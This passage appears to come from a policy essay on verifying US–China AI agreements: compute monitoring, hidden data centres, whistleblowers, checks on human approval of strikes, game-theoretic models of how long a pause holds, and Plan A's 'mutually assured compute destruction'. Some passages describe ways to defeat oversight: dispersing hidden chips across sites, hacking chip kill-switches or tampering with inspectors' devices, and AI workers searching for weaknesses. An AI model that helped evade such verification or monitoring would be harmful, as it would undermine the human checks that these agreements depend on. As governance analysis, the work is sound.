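| Secure gateway | What entered and left the site | Patterns of use | Proposed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation was correct | Very little | Tested on tiny models |
| Tamper-resistant monitors in chips | What each chip did | Depends on the design | Not yet available |

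Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects that should provide better evidence. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network recording with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This seems right, because counting is the only method in the table that is ready. A shutdown is comparatively easy to check, since a closed data centre uses hardly any electricity, but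 it would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

The devices should be cheap by comparison. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The biggest American technology companies were expected to spend $670 billion on clusters in 2026, so at that level of spending monitoring would add $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion a year. These figures leave out less visible losses, such as the time taken by memory wipes and the value of any secrets that leak.

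### What a ban on training would miss

Inference-only verification checks that chips only run approved models, but it does not show what those models are doing. A government could obey a ban on training while its existing models designed better algorithms or planned a war. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on this method. Inspectors could instead verify that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Plan A would begin with inference-only verification and add verified training later.

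*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, including who requested it, which model it used and how long it ran. The log would show how much computing went to research on more capable AI. In the paper's example, an agreement cuts that share from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent.

They accept that a company could cheat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Even if that meant 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company could not claim to have cut its share to 20 percent while it was still at 66 percent. But it might hide a rise from 20 to 25 percent, which would matter if better algorithms made each chip much more productive.

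### Looking for undeclared sites

Suppose the world has computing power equal to 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and somebody hides 1 percent of it, or the equivalent of 200,000 chips. A 16-chip cluster, which Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take about two years to reach the banned level of training. The hidden chips could in principle reach it in about an hour and a half, so 1 percent is far too much to leave hidden under an agreement meant to prevent any large training run.

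Hidden compute is much less of a threat to an agreement that only tries to stop one side from pulling ahead. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as it roughly did in the comparison of American and Chinese labs, a project with a hidden 1 percent of the world's compute would move at a tenth of the speed of one with all of it, and would need ten years to make the same progress as the other could make in one. The AI Futures Project similarly calculates that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

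Better algorithms shorten that time. If they keep cutting the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, then in a little over four years the hidden 1 percent could do what all the world's chips can do today. If limits on research slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, this would take about 11 years. The open publication that Plan A requires would also let a secret project use every improvement without doing the research itself.

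Cheaper chips add to the problem. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the price of computing power falls 30 percent a year. If that continued for ten years, a hidden cluster that costs $6 billion today would cost about $170 million.

If an obedient superintelligence already exists, a secret site doesn't need to train one. Its owner could copy the weights onto the hidden chips. If the site had 1 percent of the world's chips, it could run 1 percent as many AI workers as all the world's chips could support. That would probably not decide an industrial competition, but it might be plenty for designing a pathogen or planning a surprise attack.

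Finding the site is partly ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues suggest combining satellite images and other public information with spies' reports and records of chip sales and electricity use. Two hundred thousand chips would use about 300 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. A cheat could divide them among 100 sites that each used three megawatts, no more than a factory might use. But if each site had a 5 percent chance of being discovered in a given year, the chance of at least one being discovered that year would be 99 percent. Dividing the chips would also slow training, because the corrections would have to travel between sites.

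A treaty could let each side demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a building it suspects. The host might have a good reason to object, especially if the building is on a military base. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand such inspections since 1997, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The right may still deter cheating when governments hesitate to use it, though less than if they used it routinely.

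### People who report violations

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. If 500 people know about it and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 99 percent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 39 percent. Protecting people who report violations could therefore be as useful as a good detector.

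A treaty could give staff at AI projects a private way to reach inspectors, money to live on and asylum for their families. Inspectors could also interview staff outside the country, as a 2002 UN resolution allowed them to do with Iraqi scientists. These measures would work best where people can travel and contact foreigners. A government that watched its scientists closely could prevent most of them from using these protections.

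Some reports will be false. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the United States used it in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Inspectors need a way to test a claim before a government acts on it.

Controllable AI would weaken this safeguard. If AI did nearly all the work and only 20 people knew about the project, each with a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would fall from 99 percent to 18 percent. An AI that reliably obeyed its principal would not report the project unless someone had ordered it to.

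### Showing that people really decide

Rules about who makes decisions are much harder to check than rules about chips. Suppose two states with obedient superintelligences adopt the half-hour rule for strikes on each other's territory. The chips, cables and missiles would look the same whether an officer used the half hour to consider each strike or approved every strike without reading about it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons to face severe political obstacles, because governments do not want rivals examining their weapons.

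A rival could at least time the responses. If a state's missiles always took more than half an hour to respond to an event, that would be consistent with the rule, though it wouldn't prove that anyone was thinking during that time. If they responded within 90 seconds, no officer could have followed the rule. Timing the responses requires no access to the state's computers, but it works only in a war or an exercise.

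Inspectors could also count the officers who approve strikes. If each strike takes half an hour to consider, one officer can consider 48 in 24 hours. To approve 1,000 strikes in a day, as at the start of the war with Iran, a state would need 21 officers on duty at every moment. If it approved that many with only ten on duty, some of them must have broken the rule, even if every order carried a signature.

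Signed records would add some evidence. A device that only an officer could operate might stamp each approval with the time, and inspectors could later check a random sample of these times against the times of the AI's recommendations. A state could cheat by giving the device to the AI or having an officer sign orders in advance. A lock that blocked any launch until the half-hour had passed would be harder to evade, though only on the weapons that inspectors had seen. The United States has used code locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, but to stop unauthorised use, which it wants to prevent anyway. It would have more reason to bypass a lock that slowed it down in a war.

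None of this shows whether officers use their judgement. Observers at an exercise could test that by planting ten bad recommendations among many good ones. Officers who normally catch half of such mistakes would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of missing all ten, so missing them all would suggest that their approval was a formality. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm, which required European states to invite observers to large exercises, provides some precedent. But a government could send its most careful officers to the exercise and behave differently in a war.

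The officers are probably the best source of information, because thousands of them would know how the system really worked and some would eventually retire or defect. Inspecting the AI's instructions might also help, and rivals might use such inspections to make promises to each other, but a rival can change its software in minutes.

Together, these methods could give a fair idea of what armed forces do in peacetime, but they would give much less assurance about the first hour of a war, when the rule matters most. Negotiators could make checking easier by specifying delays, numbers of officers and physical locks. No inspector could measure whether people were "involved", the standard in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit.

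### When openness threatens security

Building weapons is expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but that monitoring can also show a rival how to attack. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, no agreement will be acceptable to both.

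Suppose a state would have to open a third of its missile sites to convince its rival that it wasn't cheating, but the rival could destroy the state's forces once it knew where a quarter of them were. No amount of openness would satisfy both sides, and they would continue to build weapons even if neither wanted to attack.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had good reason to fear inspections. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence agencies had used UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

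The same conflict affects nearly every check on AI. A list of data centres can guide an attack, and a computer that repeats a rival's work might leak the rival's methods. The leader in AI has the most methods to protect, while a weaker state might not want its rival to learn how few chips it has.

Rivals can already see some of what they would have to declare. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, so the arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Large data centres are also visible from above, so declaring them reveals less than declaring a hidden missile would. This visibility helps in checking the 99 percent of compute in large sites, but not workloads or military command.

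Careful design of inspections can also limit what inspectors learn. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what came out of the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in the United States. Neither group needed free access to the production lines. Network limits and power meters could work similarly, because they restrict or measure what enters or leaves a site. Amodo recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep model weights and customer data private.

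This answers Coe and Vaynman well where the devices work, but both sides also have to trust the devices. A device built by the host might give false readings, and one built by the inspectors might spy on the host. Each side could inspect the design and pick at random which of several identical devices to install and which to take apart. This makes tampering riskier but doesn't rule it out.

Publishing all AI research, as Plan A proposes, would leave inspectors with much less to steal, though it would not protect military plans. American companies would also have to give up very valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose part of its lead. A researcher who works on auditing AI companies thinks a more limited system, based on outside auditors, is more likely.

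Military secrecy becomes the main difficulty once armed forces depend on superintelligence. If the same data centre is used to run hospitals and plan military campaigns, a record of its traffic could reveal when an attack is coming. The rivals could agree to keep military work in separate sites, where inspectors would count the chips and measure the power but not look at the work. If each side put 5 percent of its compute in such sites, and research speed still grew with the square root of compute, each could do secret research there at about 22 percent of the speed it would reach with all its compute. Capping the links between racks would slow any training further but would not limit how a government used its existing AI in a war.

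## Working out how long an agreement can hold

Catching a cheat helps only if there is still time to respond. Suppose a rival's secret project needs six months to pull ahead. A government that takes two months to confirm a report of the project, and another month to restart its own laboratories, has to receive the report within the first three months. If inspectors find the project in the fifth month, the government won't have time to confirm the report and restart its laboratories before the rival pulls ahead.

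A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint. The response window is the time its rival has to act before the advantage becomes decisive. Ikle (1960) warned in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection would probably not deter a party that expected to gain more from cheating than it would lose. An agreement therefore has to leave each party with a response that works and enough time to carry it out.

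In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long the response window might be if two countries paused AI development, and finds that the window shrinks even while both comply.

### How quickly a follower could catch up

The model has a leader and a follower. It measures the leader's capability, F, on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the software engineering in machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's monthly progress is

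F′ = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the leader's compute, x is the share it spends on making models more capable, and φ(F) is how productive research is with models of capability F. Better models speed up research, so φ(1) is ten times φ(0). Compute doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. At full speed, the leader goes from capability 0 to capability 1 in 18 months.

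The follower's capability, B, grows by

B′ = a × 2^(t/12) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ(F − B)

where t is the time in months. The part containing a is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. The part containing δ is diffusion, or knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap between them.

Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the lead, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. When u = 3.9, the multiplier is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up, compared with six for a follower that learned nothing from the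 leader.

These two figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan set the model to match them, which implies that the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share. Under the constant-speed formula, it would be 94 percent if the lead were four months and 58 percent if it were eight.

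Suppose both countries pause but keep adding chips. The gap between them stays the same, but after two years the follower has 16 times as much compute as at the start, so its own research would run four times as fast. If it broke out then, it would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. Tests of the two countries' models would not reveal this, because the models would not have changed.

A fixed time limit for detecting secret projects therefore becomes inadequate over time. Inspectors who are sure to find a project within ten months are fast enough on the first day. By month 12, the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so a secret project could overtake the leader before the inspectors report it.

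### When monitoring stops being worth its cost

Closer monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but only while both countries are willing to pay for it. To find that limit, Gan uses a game in which each country either keeps to the pause or secretly advances. A country's own payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split the 4 equally if they make the same choice. Otherwise, the one that advances gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause, for example, gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

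Without monitoring, the agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, inspectors may discover a breakout in time for the other country to restart, in which case both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 percent. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and have w months to discover the breakout in time, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w to deter cheating.

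Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause compared with a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which is the critical window. As the pause goes on, the follower's window and the payoffs change as follows:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff from a mutual pause after paying for monitoring |
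|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would end up with less than the 1.0 it could get by racing, so it would refuse to fund the monitoring.

Even before then, the agreement depends on both governments being rational. Monitoring just strong enough to deter a rational government would still let 68 percent of breakouts succeed, and a reckless government might try one. To cut that figure to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to give up about 5.2, over three times what it gains from the agreement.

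### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results for a pause planned to last 36 months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
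| Both countries do matching safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Requiring both countries to do the same safety research helps because the follower's safety knowledge otherwise grows only half as fast as the leader's. If the agreement included this requirement and inspectors could confirm compliance, a mutual pause would be about a third less likely to end in catastrophe. The pause would then be worth more to both countries and a breakout would be less tempting, and the critical window would fall to 5.44 months.

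An agreement is hardest to keep between countries that are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts six months behind. If the two are also equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so how long the agreement can hold depends on how large a lead the cheater needs to win. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if winning takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it cannot begin if six months' worth is enough.

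All these dates are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The model leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspections might expose. The general finding that the window shrinks as compute grows is much more reliable than any particular month.

The result also depends on how useful a temporary lead is. In the main example, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months. The leader would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something with a lasting effect, such as disabling the leader's weapons.

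### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause would run from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in the main example. The comparison is unfair to Plan A in one respect, because compute in the model grows fourfold every year, whereas Plan A would hold growth to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The model's agreement fails once compute has grown about ninefold. That would take roughly three to nine and a half years at Plan A's rates, so a five-year pause might survive.

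In other respects Plan A would be more fragile. Its pause would begin with AI as good as the top human experts and over 100 times as much compute as in 2030, so a secret project might pull ahead in far less than 12 months. Plan A would also make AI research public and let China close much of the gap in compute. The rivals would then be nearly equal, which is the hardest case for an agreement.

Forethought compares the accumulated compute to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes recursive self-improvement about five times as fast. By that estimate, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With only hours to respond, governments would have almost no time to consult anyone.

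Like the contributor to Plan A who would rather restrict chips than research, Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres while AI improves slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. This approach would also be easier to reverse, because governments could build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. It may also be safer to run large models whose reasoning people can read than smaller ones whose reasoning they can't, though that would matter less if AI was already controllable.

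Politics could end the pause before the technology does. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted much longer, but tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026.

### Restraint by one country alone

The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States start slowing its own AI development without waiting for China. Chinese companies copy American models and methods, so they would slow down too, and the United States could speed up again if they got close. Its proposed options include a monthly limit on the risk a company may run and a rule that AI research may use only models at least, say, nine months old.

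Gan finds that rules like these can make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. With no restraint, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 80 percent. A risk limit reduces the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country to 97 percent, and a rule requiring older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already highly capable. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two very dangerous programmes run at the same time for longer.

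Other kinds of restraint by the leader alone also reduce the risk. A 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers it to 29 percent, and limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute while using 25 percent for safety lowers it to 41 percent. If everyone pauses for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower than when the leader pauses alone, at 27 percent, but a mutual pause can last longer without anyone falling behind. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.

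These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as one country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it gets there too, the risk is 94 percent when the leader pauses for 12 months and 79 percent when both countries pause for 24 months. The model also assumes that the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, although China might slow down if the United States showed restraint.

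If AI can be controlled, a country that slows down alone might lose its lead, but it would not raise this kind of risk for the world.

### How control over AI changes the agreement

As in the simpler game between two states, making AI more controllable reduces the gains from an agreement. In the main example, each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs.

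Gan also ran the game with risks from the model of AI progress, for cases where full-speed development has a 75 or 25 percent chance of catastrophe. In the 75 percent case, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. The countries have a lot to gain from cooperating, but for the first 6.1 months the leader would rather let a cheating country win than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart development becomes credible only after enough safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4.

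At 25 percent, the leader would restart from the first day, but the countries gain so little from a pause that the agreement lasts only about three days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 5.3 months.

When every risk in the main example is set to zero, the example describes fully controllable AI. The gain from a mutual pause then falls to 0.6, and the chance of catching a cheat in time has to be 70 percent instead of 32 percent. The critical window becomes 54 months, compared with the 12 months that either country has at the start. The agreement can begin only if monitoring costs less than a quarter as much as in the main example.

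Fear of war could support an agreement even if the AI is controllable. If there is a 20 percent chance of a ruinous war whenever one or both countries advance, the critical window is about 6.5 months, and the agreement lasts until roughly month 21, slightly longer than in the main example. But if an open race can lead to war and one country breaking out alone cannot, the critical window is 17 months and the agreement cannot begin.

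### Responding to a breach

In 1961, Iklé asked what comes after a violation of an arms control agreement is detected. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control. Iklé distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that go further. World opinion and political protest might also pressure the violator.

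Pressure can get a violation reversed when there is plenty of time. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was hundreds of miles inland. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Washington accused it of a violation and later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until Moscow corrected the violation, but stayed in the 1972 treaty. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

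The United States could spend six years on this because the radar was unfinished and would have been of limited use without a large network of missile interceptors. Two years into the pause in Gan's example, it would have less than six months. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that quibbling over legal details in the debate about Soviet violations distracted people from the state of American forces. A government could easily spend six months arguing over whether a training run counted as a breach.

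The simplest response to a breach is to restart the paused programme. In the main example, a country that discovers one would want to do this, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But each month that restarting takes shortens the time the agreement can hold by about four months, so a country that dismissed its researchers during the pause would be a much less reliable partner than one that kept a team ready.

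Agreeing beforehand on what should trigger a response would also save time. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a similar approach to slowing AI. The two countries would choose warning signs in advance, such as an unusual rise in chip use or a rapid increase in the research that AI does by itself. Specified development steps would slow or stop when those signs appeared.

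A scheduled restart protects the leader even if cheating goes undetected. If a pause lasts less than 12 months, the leader starts again before a follower that cheated from the first day could catch up. The countries could then renew the pause after inspectors had confirmed that neither had advanced, but each pause would have to be shorter than the one before. After a first pause of 12 months, the second could last about eight and a half months and the third about six and a half.

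**Trade penalties.** Restarting only puts a cheat back in the race it would have been in without an agreement, but a trade penalty could leave it worse off than that. If sanctions reduced a caught cheat's payoff in the main example from 1.0 to 0.5, the agreement would last until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. Reducing the payoff to zero would extend the agreement to nearly month 31.

Sanctions usually take years to do much damage, however, and a cheat that expects to win within months may expect to get them lifted afterwards. Cutting off chip sales would work faster against a country that imports its chips, but would have less effect on one that had a stockpile or made its own. Sanctions also hurt the economy of the country that imposes them. After a breach, that country might prefer to restart its own programme and keep trading, so the cheat may not believe the threat of sanctions.

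### Disabling a rival's compute

The response under Plan A would be much harsher. New data centres would either have switches that the rival controls or stand in third countries where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. The United States would build in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build in Canada. The chips in these data centres would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country.

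If China discovered an American breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same to China's. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to remove the compute built since the agreement, so that neither side could race faster than before the agreement. Both countries would deliberately make their data centres easy to destroy, unlike states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI without an agreement.

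**False alarms.** Radar can detect incoming missiles, but there may be no equally clear sign that a country is secretly building superintelligence. The critique *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* compares this to nuclear deterrence in which a panel of experts who often disagree must decide whether anyone has launched. If each of two countries had a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other was secretly building superintelligence, the chance of at least one such mistake between 2029 and 2040 would be 36 percent.

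A government might also use the switch for another reason, such as to win a trade dispute or because it thought its own economy could manage better without chips. In 2040, under Plan A, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. Each country would keep its share of the older chips in storage. If only those survived, the United States would have 80 percent of the remaining compute and China 8 percent, according to Forethought. An American president could therefore gain a large advantage by starting the destruction, which might make China reluctant to sign.

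*ai 2040 is it actually a deal* also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, whereas the World Trade Organization has one for trade disputes. One of the plan's designers replied that governments could handle disputes case by case, and that even this would be much better than no agreement. That may be true, but a government that must either ignore a small breach or wreck two economies will probably ignore the breach, and its rival can then try a slightly larger one. A series of smaller responses, starting with a compulsory inspection and a partial shutdown, would make this gradual cheating less attractive.

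A country planning a breakout could secretly hack its chips to disable their switches, or tamper with inspectors' equipment. It might have millions of AI workers searching for weaknesses. Forethought suggests that developers everywhere should train their AI to refuse such work, but a government with an obedient superintelligence could order it to do the work. The country could also copy its AI's weights and new methods elsewhere before its rival destroyed the data centres, which would give it an advantage in the next race.

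The cheating country could also escalate by sending troops to defend its data centres or by attacking the forces about to strike them. Keeping each country's military away from its own data centres abroad would reduce this danger. But host governments have their own interests, as Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, and Canada might not agree to let anyone bomb buildings on its territory. If Europe caught up as well, the United States and China could each reach only part of Europe's compute, so each would need the other's help to stop a European breakout.

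Forethought mainly worries that the victim of a breach would decide not to act. Fear of retaliation deters countries from nuclear attacks, and it might also deter China from destroying American data centres. China would then lose its own data centres, along with the chip factories and robots that could replace them, which by then could make up most of its economy. Its share of compute would also fall, and the United States might already have copied its new AI to safety.

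Fear of losing control of AI might persuade China to destroy the data centres despite these consequences, but controllable AI would remove that reason. China would then do so only if it expected the United States to use its lead to dominate China and believed that destroying them could still prevent this. It would have to decide within days, or even hours, when it was least sure of either judgement.

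Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval if they detected a breach. That would make retaliation faster, but nobody could stop a mistaken strike. It would also give AI the kind of military decision that other agreements are meant to reserve for people. And if the AI still obeyed its government, the government could call off the strike at the last moment, so a rival might doubt the threat as much as before.

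## Using AI systems to make promises between rivals credible

If a government can call off its AI at the last moment, its rivals have reason to doubt its promises as well as its threats. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI, mostly to explain why wars happen.

### Why rational states fight

War is destructive, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each of them. Each expects 40 from war, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considers three things that could stop rational leaders from agreeing on such a division: private information, indivisible stakes, and commitment problems, in which a bargain fails because one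 side would have reason to break it later.

A state knows more than its rival about its own strength and has a reason to exaggerate it. If each state in the example believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of the 100 gives both that much. They could compare evidence, but a state that explained how it planned to win would help its rival prepare.

AI may at first make rivals less sure of each other's strength because, as *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* points out, a rival's models are hard to assess from a distance. Later, controllable superintelligence might help. Two governments could give their secrets to an AI on a sealed computer, and the AI would reveal only a settlement that both should accept. The AI would need a way to check those secrets, because governments bluff. The Soviet Union, for example, reportedly flew the same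 planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look bigger.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war, because states can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots. Superintelligence could produce enormous wealth for such payments. But only one state can dominate the others. If two states drew lots for dominance, the loser would have to stand aside while the winner took it. The loser would also have to trust the winner afterwards, which is a commitment problem.

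Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. If whoever strikes first wins 55 percent of the time, each state in the example will keep the peace for a share of 45 or more. If the first striker wins 65 percent of the time, each wants at least 55, and they can't both get it. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has caused wars by itself, but thinks it leaves less room for agreement.

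A concession can also strengthen the state that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. Giving a rival chips or model weights carries the same risk, because the rival would be stronger in the next negotiation.

The most serious case for AI is a state that is about to become much stronger. In Fearon's model, its weaker future rival attacks now if

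δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and next year, c is what a war would cost the declining state, and δ is how much a state values next year compared with this one. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so that holding it forever is worth 10. If the rising state has an even chance of winning now, the results are:

| Rising state's chance of winning next year | When the declining state attacks now |
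|---|---|
| 55% | Never |
| 57% | If war would cost it less than 1.3 |
| 60% or more | If war would cost it less than 4 |

The rising state can offer this year's entire yield to prevent the attack, but it can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. The threshold stops at 4 because the rising state can never demand more than the whole territory.

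Powell (2006) traces all these commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. Controllable superintelligence could cause the largest and fastest shift yet, so it probably makes commitment harder overall, even if it helps rivals exchange information. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. If it did, nobody could punish it for breaking its earlier promises.

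### Promises that a much stronger state would keep

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage to destroy other countries' sovereignty. A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but a government that no longer needs other countries may not care. Spending money to show good faith doesn't rule out plans for conquest, because a government with such plans would spend the same amount. Avoiding a war until it is ready is worth even more to it.

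A deposit that the government loses if it breaks its promise works better, because it makes conquest less profitable. However, if conquest is worth 100 to the government, it still gains 90 after losing a deposit of 10. A deposit worth 5 percent of the economy today would be worth only 0.5 percent after the economy had grown tenfold. A state strong enough to conquer its rivals might also take the deposit back by force.

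Sincerity isn't enough to make a promise credible. Better lie detectors might show that a president meant to keep a treaty, but she could change her mind once she had overwhelming power, or lose office to someone who had never made the promise.

Even so, a promise can prevent a war without being completely believable. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it for conquest. The combined risk is 10 percent. Measures that lowered the chance of conquest from 40 to 20 percent would reduce the combined risk to 5 percent, which might be low enough for the rival not to attack.

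A more ambitious approach is to make breaking the promise impossible. One idea is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression, but its sensors would have to recognise aggression correctly, and its owner could still build other weapons. AI might allow a more general version, in which the promise is part of the program that makes a state's decisions.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. In the earlier game between two states, each got 6 if both kept people making decisions and 3 if both delegated to AI. A state that delegated alone got 8 and left its rival with 1. Suppose a state submits this program:

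*If the other program is identical to this one, keep people deciding. Otherwise, delegate.*

If both states submit this program, the texts match and each state gets 6. If one state submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other state's program delegates and the state that deviated gets at most 3. Neither state can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium even though the states play only once. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

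Comparing programs' texts is a fragile test, because one extra space could make two programs that would otherwise cooperate defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that checks behaviour instead. FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In this game, cooperating means keeping people in charge. As long as the logic it uses is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

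Two FairBots can avoid deadlock, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a system of logic that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S.

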